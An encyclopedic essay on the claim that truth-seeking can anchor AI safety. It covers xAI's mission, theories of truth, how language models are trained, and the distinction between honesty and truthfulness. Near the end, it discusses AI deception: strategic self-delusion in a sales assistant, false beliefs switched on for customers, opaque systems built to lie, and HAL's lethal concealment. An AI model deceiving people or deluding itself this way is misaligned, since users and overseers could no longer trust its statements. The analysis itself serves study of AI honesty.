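# Objective truth as an anchor for advanced AI, and what truth-seeking means for a machine

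## The claim that truth can anchor AI systems

According to the claim that truth can anchor artificial intelligence, an AI system built to find out what is true would be reliable, and perhaps safe, because the truth is the same for everyone and does not depend on its makers' opinions. The claim's most prominent advocate is the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In July 2023 Musk introduced xAI, a company he had founded to compete with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and said he meant to make its systems safe by making them "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He thought such a system would favour humanity because a universe with humanity in it is more interesting than one without. Its makers would also not have to decide whose morality to program into it. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), a blog post critical of the plan, quotes the remarks at length.

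Musk had tried out the idea three months earlier under the name TruthGPT. He told Fox News that a system that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to annihilate humans "because we are an interesting part of the universe" (Inquirer, *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, 2023). At the xAI launch talk on 14 July, covered in Bloomberg's *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’* (McBride and Metz, 2023), he said the company's purpose was to understand the universe. The more exact aim, according to a machine-made transcript on Readwise, is for the system to minimize the gap between what it thinks is true and what is true, and to admit that some gap will remain.

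SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and has kept the language of truth-seeking. Its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, links xAI's Grok models to a mission of developing "truth-seeking artificial intelligence".

### Why the idea appeals

Truth appeals as an anchor mostly because it seems to avoid the question of whose morality an AI should follow. Developers train chatbots to approve of some things and decline others, and somebody has to choose which. Astral Codex Ten rejects Musk's plan, because scientists are curious about fruit flies too and usually harm them, but it shares the unease behind the plan. A company that gave its models exactly its staff's values would impose them on everyone who disagrees. Even people who like those values would lose something, because they might never find out that they were wrong, the way earlier generations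 found out they were wrong about slavery.

Truth seems like a good anchor for AI because no person or group decides what is true. Elon Musk has proposed a "Galileo test" for AI, which The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity* explains as telling the truth even when it is unpopular. Galileo was right that the Earth moves, even though the authorities and most people disagreed with him.

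Musk also worries about what he calls inversion. To make a machine good, developers have to give it some representation of goodness, which also gives it most of what it needs to represent the opposite. A small disturbance might then flip the machine from good to bad. This is known as the "Waluigi effect", after the villainous double of the Nintendo character Luigi, though according to Astral Codex Ten there is little evidence that it happens. Musk said at the launch that physics has no such opposite, so a system that holds to reality has no "not physics" to flip into and is safe from inversion.

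Musk also warns that teaching a machine to lie is dangerous. His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the crew to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it. In his account, HAL concludes that it has to deliver them dead. He puts training for "political correctness" in the same class as HAL's orders. Fortune (2023) reported that when he announced TruthGPT, he said he wanted to counter a liberal bias in ChatGPT, a rival's product.

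### Three things an anchor could be

An anchor here is something outside a system that holds its beliefs or conduct in place. Truth could do this in three ways, and advocates of truth-seeking AI tend to shift between them.

Truth could be a *constraint* that keeps a system's beliefs tied to the world. Musk argued for this in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An engineer who makes an error in a rocket design finds out when the rocket blows up, and a machine that designs rockets would find out the same way. Nobody can discover new physics while deluded about existing physics. A system constrained in this way could not become badly mistaken about the things it has to deal with, but it could still have any aims.

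Truth could also be a *common reference*, a fixed point against which people and systems check one another. Two people, a person and a machine, or two machines from rival companies could settle a dispute by checking the facts. Huffman (2026), in *Speak of “Safety”, but Mean “Control”*, reproduces a post from X, Musk's social network, whose writer is sure that this is already happening, and that political arguments that once would have continued now stop when somebody tags Grok and it answers. The writer concedes that Grok is unreliable on some topics and advises readers to phrase their questions as questions of fact rather than value. The post is one admirer's impression with no data behind it, but it shows what people hope for.

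The most ambitious hope is that truth-seeking alone will *guarantee good conduct*, so developers need not add any morality of their own. Musk's claim that a curious system would be "pro-humanity" is an example, though his wording varies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Musk, Grok, and “rigorous adherence to truth”*, quotes him as saying that "Rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI". Taken strictly, that makes truth necessary for safety, but a guarantee would require it to be sufficient. Musk also didn't promise a guarantee when Patel asked why a truth-seeking Grok would care about human consciousness. He answered that "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties", and that trying was better than not trying.

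### How a language model is made

Grok, ChatGPT and their competitors are language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, not by writing facts into them by hand. Training happens in stages, and each stage corrects the model against a different standard.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run the model over it. At every point, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", a model that gave "Canberra"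 a probability of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.51, and one that gave it 0.1 receives 2.30. If the writer put "Sydney" by mistake, a model receives a lower penalty for giving "Sydney" a higher probability, because pretraining scores predictions against what people wrote.

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which does not make it a good assistant. Preference training brings it closer. Developers show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. They use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the reward model's scores for the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.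 Sometimes another language model replaces the human raters, but in both cases the standard for a good answer is what the raters prefer.

Some tasks have results that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that has to pass certain tests. For these, developers use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a checker marks each one, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The answer key, called ground truth, comes from people or instruments and can be wrong.

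Musk emphasizes this last kind of training. At the xAI launch he pointed to the programs that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games, and a successor that learned only by playing against itself beat it 100 to 0. The rules of Go decide who has won, so the machine could learn without human opinion. In 2026 Musk told Patel that "Reality is the best verifier", meaning that a system will design a technology or propose new physics and an experiment will show whether it is right. Patel replied that a system could satisfy the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done.

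### What it means for a model to believe something

People hold most beliefs with partial confidence. A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not and, to be consistent, should have a credence of 0.3 that it will stay dry. How far evidence should move a credence depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, if someone starts with a credence of 0.5 and sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, their credence should rise to 0.8.

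Whether a language model has anything like this is less clear. Musk assumes that it does. He said at the launch that xAI must allow its AI to say what it really believes, which only makes sense if a model can believe one thing and say another. A commenter under Marcus's post doubts it, arguing that language models learn only the probabilities of tokens in a context, and asks how a model could then tell whether it was adhering to the truth.

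In a modest sense of the word, a model's beliefs are whatever its answers or internal states treat as true. This sense does not require the model to be conscious or to hold convictions as people do. A token probability is not by itself a degree of belief about the world. A model continuing a fairy tale may give "dragon" a probability of 0.9 as the next word without being 90% sure that dragons exist.

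A model's *expressed* beliefs are those that researchers infer from its answers. They can ask whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and record the probability the model assigns to "yes". They can also ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers. These methods can give different numbers, and rewording the question can change all of them.

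A model's *internal* beliefs are the ones researchers read from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a text. Researchers usually collect activations for many statements already labeled true or false, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, they have some reason to think that the network carries information about which statements are true. Expressed and internal beliefs can differ. If a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, it will say that the Earth is flat, while a probe might still classify that statement as false.

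### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the hope that truth will make AI safe can take the form of an argument with five premises:

1. Some things are true whatever anyone believes.
2. A capable system comes under pressure to believe them.
3. Systems under that pressure reach the same picture of the world.
4. A system that knows the truth acts well.
5. Developers can make a system seek the truth and tell it, and can verify that it does.

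The opening premise allows for questions that have no objective answer. Musk said at the launch that some questions come down to opinion, and that a system should answer those conditionally, by saying what the answer would be given a particular belief. People can justify the step from knowledge to good conduct in different ways. Musk bases it on curiosity, which is supposed to give a system a reason to keep humanity around. A believer in moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, could instead say that a system that learns all the facts will learn the moral ones too, and will act on them.

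Not every kind of anchor needs all five premises.

| Premise | Constraint on belief | Common reference | Guarantee of good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objective truth exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Capability pushes toward it | Yes, unless training supplies the push | Yes, unless training supplies the push | Yes, unless training supplies the push |
| 3. Systems reach the same picture | No | Yes, on the matters in dispute | Only if it must hold whoever builds the system |
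| 4. Knowing the truth brings good conduct | No | No | Yes |
| 5. Developers can instil and verify truth-seeking | Only the seeking, and only if capability does not suffice | Chiefly telling and verifying | Chiefly seeking and verifying |

The constraint requires the least. Something has to push the system's beliefs toward the facts, but it makes little difference whether that is the general pressure to be capable or training aimed at accuracy. The constraint can also hold without anyone knowing it.

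A common reference also requires agreement between systems. Two systems might each be right about the matters they deal with and still disagree about much else, perhaps because one had evidence that the other lacked, and people who consulted both would then have no common reference. Developers would also have to do more than give a system accurate beliefs. People can consult only what it tells them, so it must report those beliefs faithfully and somebody must be able to check that it does. The post that Huffman reproduces calls for open training data and an open training process so that outsiders can audit the result. Musk described a different remedy to Patel, saying that xAI was working on "debuggers" that would look inside a model and trace a mistake, or an attempt to deceive, back to the stage of training that caused it.

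Only the guarantee assumes that knowing the truth leads to acting well. It may also require different systems to agree, depending on what it is meant to achieve. A single system could seek the truth and behave well even if no other system reached the same conclusions. But Musk wanted truth-seeking to spare developers from choosing a morality. If truth-seeking systems from two companies disagreed about what matters, the choice of company would determine which view prevailed, and the question of whose morality to use would return.

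The full guarantee needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. For illustration, suppose someone's credence in each premise, given the ones before it, is 0.8. Their credence in all five should then be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, while their credence in the first two, which are enough for the constraint, should be 0.64. A low figure for all five would mean that this argument gives little reason to expect AI systems to behave well, though they might still do so for reasons unrelated to truth.

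## What it is for a statement to be objectively true

All three kinds of anchor depend on the premise that some things are true regardless of what anyone believes. Few people doubt that this holds for the boiling point of water. But philosophers disagree about what truth is, and on some accounts it depends partly on believers.

The premise also needs more exact wording, because some facts are about beliefs. "Anna thinks it is raining" states a fact, though it is true only if Anna has a certain belief. The American logician and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce addressed such cases in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), using the example of a dream. A dream depends on somebody's mind, but once somebody has had it, its content does not depend on what anyone later thinks they dreamt. Peirce defined the real as whatever has its character independently of what people think that character is.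 A statement is objectively true in this sense if it is true and no one's opinion on the matter makes it so, which means that statements about what a person or a machine believes can be objectively true.

### Correspondence

On the most familiar account, a belief is true if it corresponds to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) reconstructs a version of this account from the work of G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell. In this version, the belief that Samuel Ramey sings is true because the world contains a fact consisting of Ramey and the property of singing. The belief and the fact have the same parts in the same arrangement. The belief that Ramey dances is false if the world contains no fact consisting of Ramey and the property of dancing.

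The best argument for correspondence is that it explains error. A whole community can hold a belief sincerely and for good reasons and still be wrong, because the belief may not match the world. Correspondence usually goes with realism, the view that the world exists independently of how people think about it and that their claims are about that world. Realists also tend to accept bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which.

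The main objection is that no explanation of correspondence is fully satisfying. Matching parts works for "Ramey sings", but "Ramey does not dance" seems to need a negative fact, and philosophers who believe in facts disagree about whether negative ones exist. In 1972 Hartry Field proposed a version that needs no facts. The word "snow" refers to snow, the phrase "is white" applies to white things, and the truth of "snow is white" follows from these links. Field hoped to explain the links causally. That is plausible for snow, which people can see and touch, but it is hard to see how the number two, or wrongness, could cause anyone to say anything.

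### Coherence

According to the coherence theory, a belief is true if it fits into a coherent system of beliefs. Consistency with the system is not enough, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* explains, because two claims can each be consistent with the system and still contradict each other. Coherentists therefore require a stronger relation, such as beliefs entailing or explaining each other.

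The best argument for the coherence theory starts from how people check their beliefs. Nobody can step outside all their beliefs and compare them with the facts. Someone who doubts that the water is hot and looks at a thermometer gains another belief, about what the thermometer shows. If only beliefs can support beliefs, all checking is a search for coherence. But this argument is about how people test for truth, and a test can be fallible. A correspondence theorist can agree that people only ever compare beliefs with other beliefs and still hold that the facts make those beliefs true or false.

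Russell objected in 1907 that a coherent system of propositions need not match the world. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with some set of propositions, just as "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Coherentists answer that the system has to be one that people believe, and nobody believes the murder story. Ralph Walker replied that there must then be a fact about what people believe, which does not seem to consist in coherence with anything. Coherentists can say that a claim about what people believe is also true only because it coheres with other beliefs. That answer is consistent, but it leaves truth depending on who the believers are. If developers trained a language model to maintain the murder story in every answer and supply a matching trial record, a coherentist would have to decide whether the model counts as a believer.

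Either Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807 or she did not, but no one's system of beliefs settles which, and probably none ever will. Most coherentists therefore have to say that the claim that she did is neither true nor false. If the beliefs that count are those of living people, a large enough change in beliefs would change the truth, which conflicts with the premise that some things are true whatever anyone believes. That premise can stand if the beliefs are those of an omniscient being, but what such a being believes depends on the facts, so coherence no longer explains much about what makes a claim true.

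### Peirce and the end of inquiry

Peirce asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. He answered that a true belief is the one investigators would reach if they carried on long enough, the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". One investigator might measure the speed of light from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and another with Fizeau's apparatus on Earth. Their results differ at first, but move toward a single value as each improves their method.

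Peirce denied that any actual consensus was enough to make a claim true. He wrote that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasted. The claim would still be false, because a later species with the ability and the will to investigate would reach a different one. In his view, reality does not depend on what any finite number of people think about it, which preserves most of what the premise requires.

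William James, who popularized pragmatism, gave it a looser form. He wrote that saying an idea is useful because it is true means the same as saying it is true because it is useful. Russell objected that some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. James did add "in the long run and on the whole", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) points out, he didn't say how long the run should be. On a crude reading of James, a company that trained a model to give the answers most useful to its users could claim to have trained it for truth.

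Peirce's own account has difficulty with what he called buried secrets, such as the contents of lost books. He replied that nobody can say what science will never discover. A few years earlier, he pointed out, nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of, and nobody could guess what ten thousand more years of research would bring. The star example helps him less than he thought, because starlight still reaches us and carries the information. If every trace of Austen's day has gone, more research will not recover what happened. Nor will it show whether there is uranium in a region too far away for anyone to inspect before the universe ends.

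Cheryl Misak, a contemporary pragmatist, calls a belief true if it would withstand doubt after we had inquired as far as we fruitfully could. This definition no longer includes a prediction that inquiry will succeed, but it still gives no answer about Austen. Long inquiry is a good guide to the truth where evidence survives, but it fails as a definition of truth unless we accept that some ordinary questions about the past have no true answer.

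### Deflationism and Tarski's schema

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski set a condition for any theory of truth. For every sentence of the language it covers, the theory must imply a statement like "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." He also showed how a few rules could meet this condition for infinitely many sentences. Suppose a language has only two basic sentences, "snow is white" and "grass is green", plus the words "or" and "not". Two rules give the conditions under which the basic sentences are true. A third makes "A or B" true if and only if at least one of A and B is true, and a fourth makes "not A" true if and only if A is not true. These four rules cover every sentence in the language, however long.

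Tarski left open whether there is more to say about truth, and deflationists think there isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) says they deny that truth has a nature that philosophers could discover. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true because of Venezuela's political history, and "the Earth revolves around the sun" is true because of the physics of the solar system. On this view, the two truths have no common explanation, whereas all mammals are mammals because of their shared descent.

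Deflationists still have a use for the word "true". Someone who trusts Smith completely cannot list everything she might say, but can endorse all of it by saying that everything Smith says is true.

Using truth as an anchor presupposes that some statements are objectively true. That premise does not need a deep theory of truth, so even deflationists, who think there is little to truth, can accept it. For example, the Earth goes round the Sun, and would do so even if everybody denied it. Anyone who accepts that sentence, which does not use the word "true", has accepted a case of objective truth, whichever theory they prefer. But deflationism offers no way to tell which other claims are like it, because Tarski's schema applies equally well to "torture is wrong" and "snow is white".

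Tarski also proved that a formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. People sometimes take this to show that no machine could grasp truth. In such a language, one can code sentences as numbers and so write sentences about sentences. If the language had a predicate that applied to all its true sentences and no others, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not. With ordinary logic that is a contradiction, so no such predicate exists. One can define truth for the language only in a richer one, which has the same limit.

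A developer therefore cannot give a machine a complete definition of truth for everything it can express in its own formal language. Human mathematicians work under the same restriction. The theorem does not prevent the machine from having true beliefs, checking a calculation or assigning sensible credences.

### More than one kind of truth

Pluralists about truth, such as Crispin Wright and Michael Lynch, think that claims in different domains can be true in different ways. For Lynch, truth is a role. A true claim gets things right and is what inquiry aims at, but different properties can fill that role. For claims about material objects, the property may be correspondence, and for moral claims it may be something closer to having the best support. Lynch argues that correspondence alone leaves too much out. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory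 of Truth*, he says that if truth is always a causal link to the world, it is "a vexing question" how "two and two are four" or "torture is wrong" can be true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* lists the difficulty of drawing lines between domains among the main objections to pluralism. For example, "The interrogators treated the prisoner cruelly" is partly a report and partly a judgment. Arguments can also combine statements from different domains. Someone might argue that causing needless suffering is wrong, that a certain practice causes needless suffering, and that the practice is therefore wrong. The truth of the premises is supposed to guarantee the truth of the conclusion, so all three statements must be able to share one kind of truth. Lynch's single role is meant to provide that, though critics may ask why truth is not then simply the role itself.

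Pluralism is compatible with the premise, which is only that *some* things are objectively true. But if pluralists are right, success in one domain proves little about another. Musk's examples of reality correcting a machine come from rocketry and physics, where almost everyone would accept some form of correspondence.

### Truth and justification

Fallibilism is the view that any belief, however well supported, could turn out to be wrong. A belief can only be wrong if there is something for it to be wrong about, so fallibilism does not count against objective truth, though people sometimes think it does. Musk's aim for xAI is fallibilist, since he wants to narrow the gap between belief and truth without expecting to close it.

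Being justified is different from being right. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples and a doctor, who has no reason to suspect it, tells a healthy patient that she has an infection, the doctor's belief is justified but false. A lucky guess can be true without being justified.

The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought the distinction between truth and justification made no practical difference. He argued that people find out whether a belief is true by gathering evidence and listening to objections, which is also how they find out whether it is justified, and that there is no further step. In 1979 he wrote that, other things being equal, a true statement is simply one that our peers will "let us get away with saying", a phrase he later admitted was provocative. He accepted that people use the word "true" to caution each other, as in "that's justified, but it might not be true", but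 he held that the caution adds only "the banal thought that we might be wrong".

Taken literally, the phrase makes truth relative to an audience. Galileo's claim that the Earth moves would then have been false among his opponents and become true as astronomers accepted it, so Musk's "Galileo test" would make no sense. This kind of relativism is also hard to defend. If it is true only for relativists, no one else has a reason to accept it, and if it is true for everyone, at least one truth is not relative. Rorty's defenders can say that he was describing how people use the word "true", not defining truth, but that description would need its own support.

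Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, argues that it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the norm of truth from two weaker norms, that speakers should say only what they believe and that they should say only what they have enough evidence for. Suppose two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, and each is sincere and has good evidence from the tests they have seen. By the weaker norms, neither has done anything wrong, and they could leave the disagreement there, as two people with different favourite colours can. With a norm of truth, at least one of them is mistaken, which gives both a reason to compare their tests. Price calls this "convenient friction", which makes people engage with each other's opinions.

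Rorty could reply that a habit of seeking wider agreement would serve the same purpose. But the doctors could agree by splitting the difference, or because one outranks the other, and only a norm of truth explains why that would be the wrong way to end the dispute. Price's argument does not establish what truth is, or that every dispute has a right answer. In the X post that Huffman reproduces, the common reference ends arguments once Grok has answered, whereas on Price's account the norm of truth gives people a reason to keep arguing until they find the mistake.

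### Whether a believer could be wrong about nearly everything

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that anyone whose beliefs others can interpret must be mostly right. He imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the interpreter takes it to mean that it is raining, which assumes that the speaker can usually tell when it rains. Without such assumptions the interpreter could assign any meanings to the sentences, so working out what someone believes involves treating most of their beliefs as true.

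The interpreter might share the speaker's mistakes. Davidson answered that an interpreter who knew everything would have to use the same method and would also find the speaker mostly right. He added that the simplest beliefs are about whatever usually causes them, so a belief regularly caused by rain is about rain. These arguments would also preserve a version of the coherentist's idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that a claim's coherence with a set of beliefs is a good indication that it corresponds to the facts.

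Critics object that an all-knowing interpreter might find a badly deluded speaker impossible to interpret, and the speaker would still have false beliefs. The conclusion is also modest, since someone can be mostly right and still be wrong about everything that matters. A person with a few mistaken beliefs about vaccines has thousands of correct ones about doors and weather.

The argument applies to a language model only in part. People can easily understand its sentences because they are in their own language, and most of the everyday ones are true. But Davidson's speaker says "It is raining" because of the rain, whereas a model trained only on text produces the sentence because of other sentences. One can reply that rain caused people to write many of those sentences, and that most people's beliefs about Napoleon also come from books. But the model also learns from the writers' errors and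 inventions.

It is also unclear which of a model's outputs to count. Davidson starts from sentences that the speaker holds true, but a model asked to play a flat-earther will produce many sentences that nobody should treat as its beliefs. The argument would fit a system with cameras and instruments better. Even then, it would give people a reason to trust the system about things like doors and weather, when they want an anchor for the questions they find hard.

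### The world as it is anyway

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, asked what a description of the world would contain if it did not depend on anyone's point of view. He called such a description the absolute conception of the world. He started from the idea that knowledge is of something that is there anyway, whether or not anyone knows it.

Suppose a person sees a tomato as red and an animal with different eyes sees it as grey. Since both see the same tomato, there should be a wider description that covers the tomato and both observers, and explains why it looks different to each. That description would mention wavelengths and receptors, and would not call the tomato simply red. If one keeps removing whatever depends on the peculiarities of a particular observer, one approaches the absolute conception. Investigators very unlike humans, such as a machine without eyes, could share it.

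Williams recognized that any definite description of this world uses the terms of a particular group of thinkers, while calling it only "whatever is there" says nothing about it. Hilary Putnam and others concluded that the idea was empty. Williams answered that some human concepts depend less than others on human peculiarities, and that people can tell which. The concept of mass depends less on those peculiarities than redness does, and redness less than being amusing. That is enough for objectivity as a matter of degree, even if no one ever has the complete description.

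Williams did not expect ethics to be part of the absolute conception. If scientists come to agree on a theory, the best explanation may be that the world is as the theory describes. He thought agreement in ethics, if it ever came, would need a different kind of explanation. If he was right, the truths that depend least on anyone's point of view also contain the least about how to treat people, which is a problem for Musk's hope that truth will spare developers from choosing a morality.

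### Four statements

Many disputes that seem to be about truth are partly about what words mean or what matters. The table below separates these elements in four statements.

| Statement | Fact | Definition | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sea level, water boils at 100 °C | The temperature at which water boils under a given pressure | The Celsius scale and the standard pressure | Whether 100 is close enough for the purpose |
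| Pluto is a planet | Pluto's orbit, its shape and the other bodies near its path | What counts as a planet | Which way of sorting bodies is most useful |
| The continuum hypothesis | What follows from given axioms, and perhaps which sets exist | What counts as a set and as "larger" | Which new axioms deserve acceptance |
| Torture is wrong | What torturers do and how it affects people | What counts as torture | The wrongness itself, which may or may not also be a fact |

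The boiling point of water is the easiest case, but even there the definition has changed. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the Celsius scale used water's boiling point at standard pressure as a fixed point, so the figure of 100 was true by definition. Scientists have since redefined the scale, and careful measurements now give about 99.97 °C, though water behaves as it did before. Sea-level pressure also varies with the weather, enough to shift the boiling point by a degree or so. Once the scale, the pressure and the tolerance are fixed, correspondence theorists, Peirceans and pluralists will all agree that the statement is objectively true. A coherentist will agree that it is true, but on the grounds that it fits with other beliefs.

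The International Astronomical Union's 2006 vote changed what astronomers mean by "planet" without changing anything about Pluto. Under the new definition, a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. Whether Pluto meets the new definition or the old, looser one does not depend on anyone's opinion. More observation, of the kind Peirce relied on, will not settle which definition to use. Two AI systems using different definitions could give different answers about whether Pluto is a planet while agreeing on every fact about it.

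The accounts differ on the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can neither disprove nor prove the hypothesis. A computer that searched for a proof or a disproof from those axioms would then run forever.

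A correspondence theorist who thinks that sets exist independently of mathematicians will say that the hypothesis is true or false anyway. A coherentist will say that neither the hypothesis nor its denial is true yet, because each fits a different extension of the axioms. A Peircean will call the hypothesis true only if mathematicians would eventually find grounds to settle it. Deflationists can supply the relevant instance of Tarski's schema, but they cannot work out from the schema whether the question has an answer.

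The theories differ in another way over "torture is wrong." On a strict correspondence theory, the statement is true only if it corresponds to a moral fact. Moral realists believe that there is such a fact. Others who accept the theory but reject moral facts must conclude that the statement is false, or that it is not the kind of statement that can be true. Misak, a pragmatist, thinks that moral beliefs can be true because they have to be responsive to evidence and argument. Deflationists who condemn torture will also call the statement true, since they think that doing so adds nothing to saying that torture is wrong.

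Moral realists can point out that people speak of earlier generations *finding out* that slavery was wrong, as if it had been wrong before they noticed. This is some evidence that moral facts exist, but it is stronger evidence of how people think about morality. It is a separate question whether a machine that knew any such facts would be motivated by them.

So we can safely assume that there is an objective truth about the boiling point, and about whether Pluto is a planet once "planet" has a fixed meaning. It is an open question whether there is one about the continuum hypothesis or the morality of torture, so an argument that relies on objective truth in those areas has to defend that assumption.

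### Truth and "ground truth"

Machine learning has a much simpler working notion of truth. Developers train and score a model against ground truth, which in practice is a set of labels, and the model counts as more accurate the more closely its outputs match them. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) describes how much human choice goes into the labels. Somebody has to choose the categories, the data and the labellers. OpenAI used 40 English-speaking workers to judge answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and acknowledged considerable disagreement among them. The disagreement no longer shows once developers turn such judgments into a single training signal.

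The four statements show that labels can stand for quite different things. A boiling point in a data set may be a measurement. A label that calls Pluto a planet may reflect only the year someone compiled the data. If a question in set theory has no settled answer, any label of "true" or "false" is too definite. A label that marks an act as wrong records the labeller's judgment, whether or not there is also a moral fact.

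Labels can be correct and still leave out important information. Munn and colleagues cite research on medical AI systems that failed unexpectedly in real healthcare. The labels recorded doctors' conclusions but not how the doctors reached them, which depended on years of undocumented experience.

Suppose that 5 of the 100 labels in an answer key are wrong. A system that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and one that has learned the key's mistakes will score 100%. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as a misconception that the labellers share, training will push a model toward them, because the key is the only standard used to correct it. Munn and colleagues give the extreme example of a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500. It would place the Earth at the centre of the universe, in agreement with nearly everything in its data.

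They go too far when they describe ostensibly objective truth in AI as always subjective. People chose the Celsius scale, but the temperature at which water boils doesn't depend on that choice. They also argue that language models cannot use the correspondence account of truth, because a model has no way to compare its outputs with reality. This confuses what makes a belief true with how anyone checks it. If a model's answers treat Canberra as the capital of Australia, the belief they express is true because Canberra is the capital, even if the model has only had text as evidence. Such a model lacks a means of checking, which developers can partly supply by letting it run code or read instruments.

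People have to check the labels in a similar way. If the 5 wrong answers fit well with the other 95, nobody will find them by studying the answer key. Someone has to repeat the measurement or examine the patient again.

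## Accuracy, honesty and truth-seeking told apart

Someone who repeats a measurement to check a label is seeking the truth, which is different from already having it or telling it to others. The phrase "truth-seeking AI" tends to conflate the three. Five terms help to distinguish them.

*Accuracy* is how closely a system's beliefs or statements match the facts. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that claims made with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time. *Truthfulness* means saying only what is true, and *honesty* means saying only what one believes. *Truth-seeking* means gathering and weighing evidence to make one's beliefs more accurate, which can include giving up beliefs one started with.

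Any two of these can come apart.

| Present | Absent | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calibration | A system gets 95 of 100 questions right but claims only 60% confidence in each answer |
| Accuracy | Truthfulness | A shopping assistant has the correct specifications and tells a customer that a phone supports 5G when it doesn't |
| Honesty | Accuracy | A doctor whose laboratory swapped two blood samples sincerely tells a healthy patient that she has an infection |
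| Accuracy | Truth-seeking | A pupil memorizes a correct textbook and would have memorized a wrong one just as readily |
| Calibration | Truthfulness | A system marks 100 answers "70% sure", and 30 of them are false |
| Calibration | Honesty | A forecaster who can usually tell when it will rain reports the yearly average chance every day instead |
| Calibration | Truth-seeking | A forecaster reports the yearly average every day because he never looks at the weather |
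| Truthfulness | Honesty | A man tries to mislead a traveller about a train, but he has misread the timetable and gives the right time |
| Truthfulness | Truth-seeking | A speaking clock gives the right time and investigates nothing |
| Truth-seeking | Honesty | An investment firm researches a company thoroughly, then misleads its rivals about what it found |

Calibration is the easiest to overrate. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 50, 5 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella.

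The investment firm is the troubling case for anyone who wants truth as a common reference, because its beliefs may be very accurate and still be of no use to the people it talks to.

### Truthfulness or honesty

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) asked which standard society should hold AI systems to. They define a truthful system as one whose statements are all true, or nearly all, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. They call a system "undeluded" if it believes only true things. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that never says anything is trivially truthful and honest, so developers must also aim to have it answer questions.

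Honesty looks like the fairer demand, since nobody can avoid every mistake. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness, for three reasons.

Truthfulness is easier to check than honesty because an examiner only has to compare a statement with the world. To check honesty, the examiner has to know what the system believes, and it is unclear what beliefs, if any, we should attribute to a language model. A developer who wanted a system to lie without being caught could also build one whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

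An honesty rule can encourage self-deception in a system. Suppose trainers reward a sales assistant for each sale and penalize it whenever its words contradict its beliefs. The assistant can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe that the product is excellent. Evans and colleagues call this strategic delusion. It could arise by accident in training, or a developer could produce it on purpose, perhaps switching the false belief on only when the system talks to customers.

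The third reason is about systems made of many parts. A company's spokesperson might sincerely tell the public something that other staff know is false. Most people would say that the company has lied, even though the spokesperson has not. A network of AI systems could likewise produce falsehoods without any one system saying something it disbelieves.

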